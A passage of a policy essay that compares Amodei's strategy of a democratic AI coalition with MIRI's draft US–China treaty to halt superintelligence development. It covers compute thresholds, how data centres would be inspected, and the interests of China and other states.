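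Amodei's answer would only partly reassure the Chinese government. He rejects a commitment to overthrow it but hopes AI will weaken it, which affects what agreements the government would sign.

Suppose a government values its survival at 100, and the trade and technology that come with a deal at 10. It thinks it has a 70% chance of surviving without the deal, which is worth 70. If the deal would make its rivals strong enough to cut that chance to 60%, signing is worth

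0.6 × (100 + 10) = 66

so it refuses. The trade and technology would have to be worth about 17 before it signed. A believable guarantee that raised its chance of survival to 75% would make the original deal worth 82.5, without the other side having to offer any more chips.

Such a guarantee is subject to the commitment problem. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government publicly cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons.

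Hostility does not always prevent a treaty, however. In 1982 Ronald Reagan predicted that Marxism-Leninism would end up on the "ash-heap of history". Five years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. Both countries still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Moscow did not have to trust Reagan's intentions.

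China also has nuclear weapons, which makes its government much safer than Gaddafi's was. Amodei's strategy threatens Beijing most if the leading side's AI makes those weapons unreliable. A coalition that wanted China to sign an agreement would therefore do well to offer limits on AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, even if it kept criticizing China's treatment of its own people.

### What China and other countries ask for

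The Chinese government's documents particularly stress equality between political systems. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of AI to interfere in another country's social system. Amodei's coalition would conflict with the first two principles because it would deny chips to its adversaries. AI that weakened authoritarian rule from within, as he hopes, would count as interference.

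The initiative also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control, and discussing a new international institution within the UN. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. A July 2025 action plan again gives the UN a central role and calls for more help for developing countries.

These positions suit a country that has fewer chips than its rival and wants export controls lifted, so they are weak evidence of how China would act if it were ahead. China is also less restrained in practice than in its documents. Anthropic points out that it has exported surveillance technology that other autocrats use to stifle dissent. None of the three documents proposes letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, although any serious limit on training would require such inspections.

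Many governments outside both camps mainly want access to AI and a vote on its rules. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries use the technology. Each had more than 100 sponsors and passed without a vote, so most countries evidently saw no need to choose between them. In 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN. India joined Pax Silica the following year.

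These countries might object to a coalition of democracies, but they could object just as strongly to rules that Washington and Beijing made alone. Their demand for more access to AI also conflicts with strict limits on building it.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The main alternative to Amodei's strategy is for the United States and China to stop the race together. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. The treaty would prevent anyone from building such AI, potentially for decades, until researchers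 could do so safely. People could keep using existing AI.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
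| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

The ban starts at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times that much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict before training how capable a model will be, and because better algorithms keep increasing what the same computing power can achieve.

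By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would have only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers to watch, because few people have the necessary skills.

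### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to register its chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Such a cluster would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the level that is banned.

Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips from its size and power use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records, inspections and informants would help to find these smaller clusters.

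At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that run a finished one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore permit ordinary use but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Devices inside the chips might later replace some visits, but secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

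Even perfect inspection would not stop a country from openly quitting. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s could pass the training limit in about three hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, would take them about four months, or 12 days with a million chips. Scher and colleagues admit that they accepted a shorter warning time to let people keep using AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer but much harder politically.

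### The leverage behind the draft

The draft relies mainly on fear shared by Washington and Beijing. If both governments believed that failure meant extinction, neither could gain much by threatening to walk away, and equal terms would make sense. The United States would give up its lead, and the two countries would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto over its decisions.

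China would also get easier access to chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales between members. That would undo much of the current American policy. But both governments would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, so Washington could still keep the most advanced ones out of China.

The draft relies on coercion against other countries. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If sanctions failed to stop a country from developing superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The two leading countries could not enforce the chip ban alone, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control essential steps in chip production. Scher and colleagues leave room for other powerful states on the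 council, and suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

Article XII of the draft forbids using military action against dangerous AI as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. That addresses a fear that Amodei's answer leaves unresolved, although the commitment problem applies to this promise too. The article is much less convincing as a way to discipline the United States or China, because an attack on either one's data centres could start a nuclear war, and each could probably veto a finding against itself.

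Ryan's complaint about legitimacy also applies to this design. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the council could reject their advice and change the treaty without them. A country such as Brazil might have even less influence under this treaty than in a coalition of democracies, which it could hope to join on equal terms.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. The United States and China could first promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or financial systems, and begin tracking chips. They could then set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and announce very large training runs in advance. Other countries could join using the same reporting forms. In a third stage, governments would negotiate binding limits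 and test inspection methods, and the full treaty would follow.

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not announced anything like the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

The gradual route may be too slow to achieve the draft's purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would also have to restrict how people used existing models. A year after they published the draft, METR estimated that AI's help explained about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's models. That is well short of full automation, but it suggests limits on training alone may soon be insufficient.

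### What the two camps disagree about

One factual disagreement is whether AI or autocracy is the bigger danger. The two risks are connected, because a government can use AI to stay in power only if people still control AI:

P(lasting autocracy) = P(people keep control) × P(lasting autocracy if they do)

Suppose two people agree that lasting autocracy is 40% likely if people keep control of AI. One thinks people have a 90% chance of keeping control, so she puts the overall risk of lasting autocracy at 36%. The other puts that chance at 30%, so he sees a 12% risk of lasting autocracy and a 70% risk of losing control. He may prefer a treaty with Beijing even if he thinks no better of its government than she does.

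Amodei thinks AI itself is dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They therefore disagree with him less about whether the danger is serious than about whether democracies can reduce it without first securing a lead.

They also start from a similar estimate of the current lead. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for 2026. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to include China in a halt, while Anthropic sees it as a reason to tighten controls and aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Washington closes the loopholes and China is still only six months behind in 2028, Anthropic's strategy will have failed to meet its own goal. A lead of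 18 months would answer Abiri's claim that leads do not last, but it would not show that the two countries had become less hostile.

Whether inspectors can verify the rules depends on what the rules cover. Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are conspicuous and rely on specialized suppliers, and international inspectors already monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can work in an ordinary building and much of the knowledge has harmless uses. The draft treaty needs inspections of both data centres and algorithm research to succeed, because secret advances in algorithms would gradually make its chip limits useless.

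The United States and China could soon test the easier part by each letting the other's engineers try to detect banned training at one data centre, using models that contain no secrets. This would not require Washington to relax its chip controls or Beijing to accept permanent second place.
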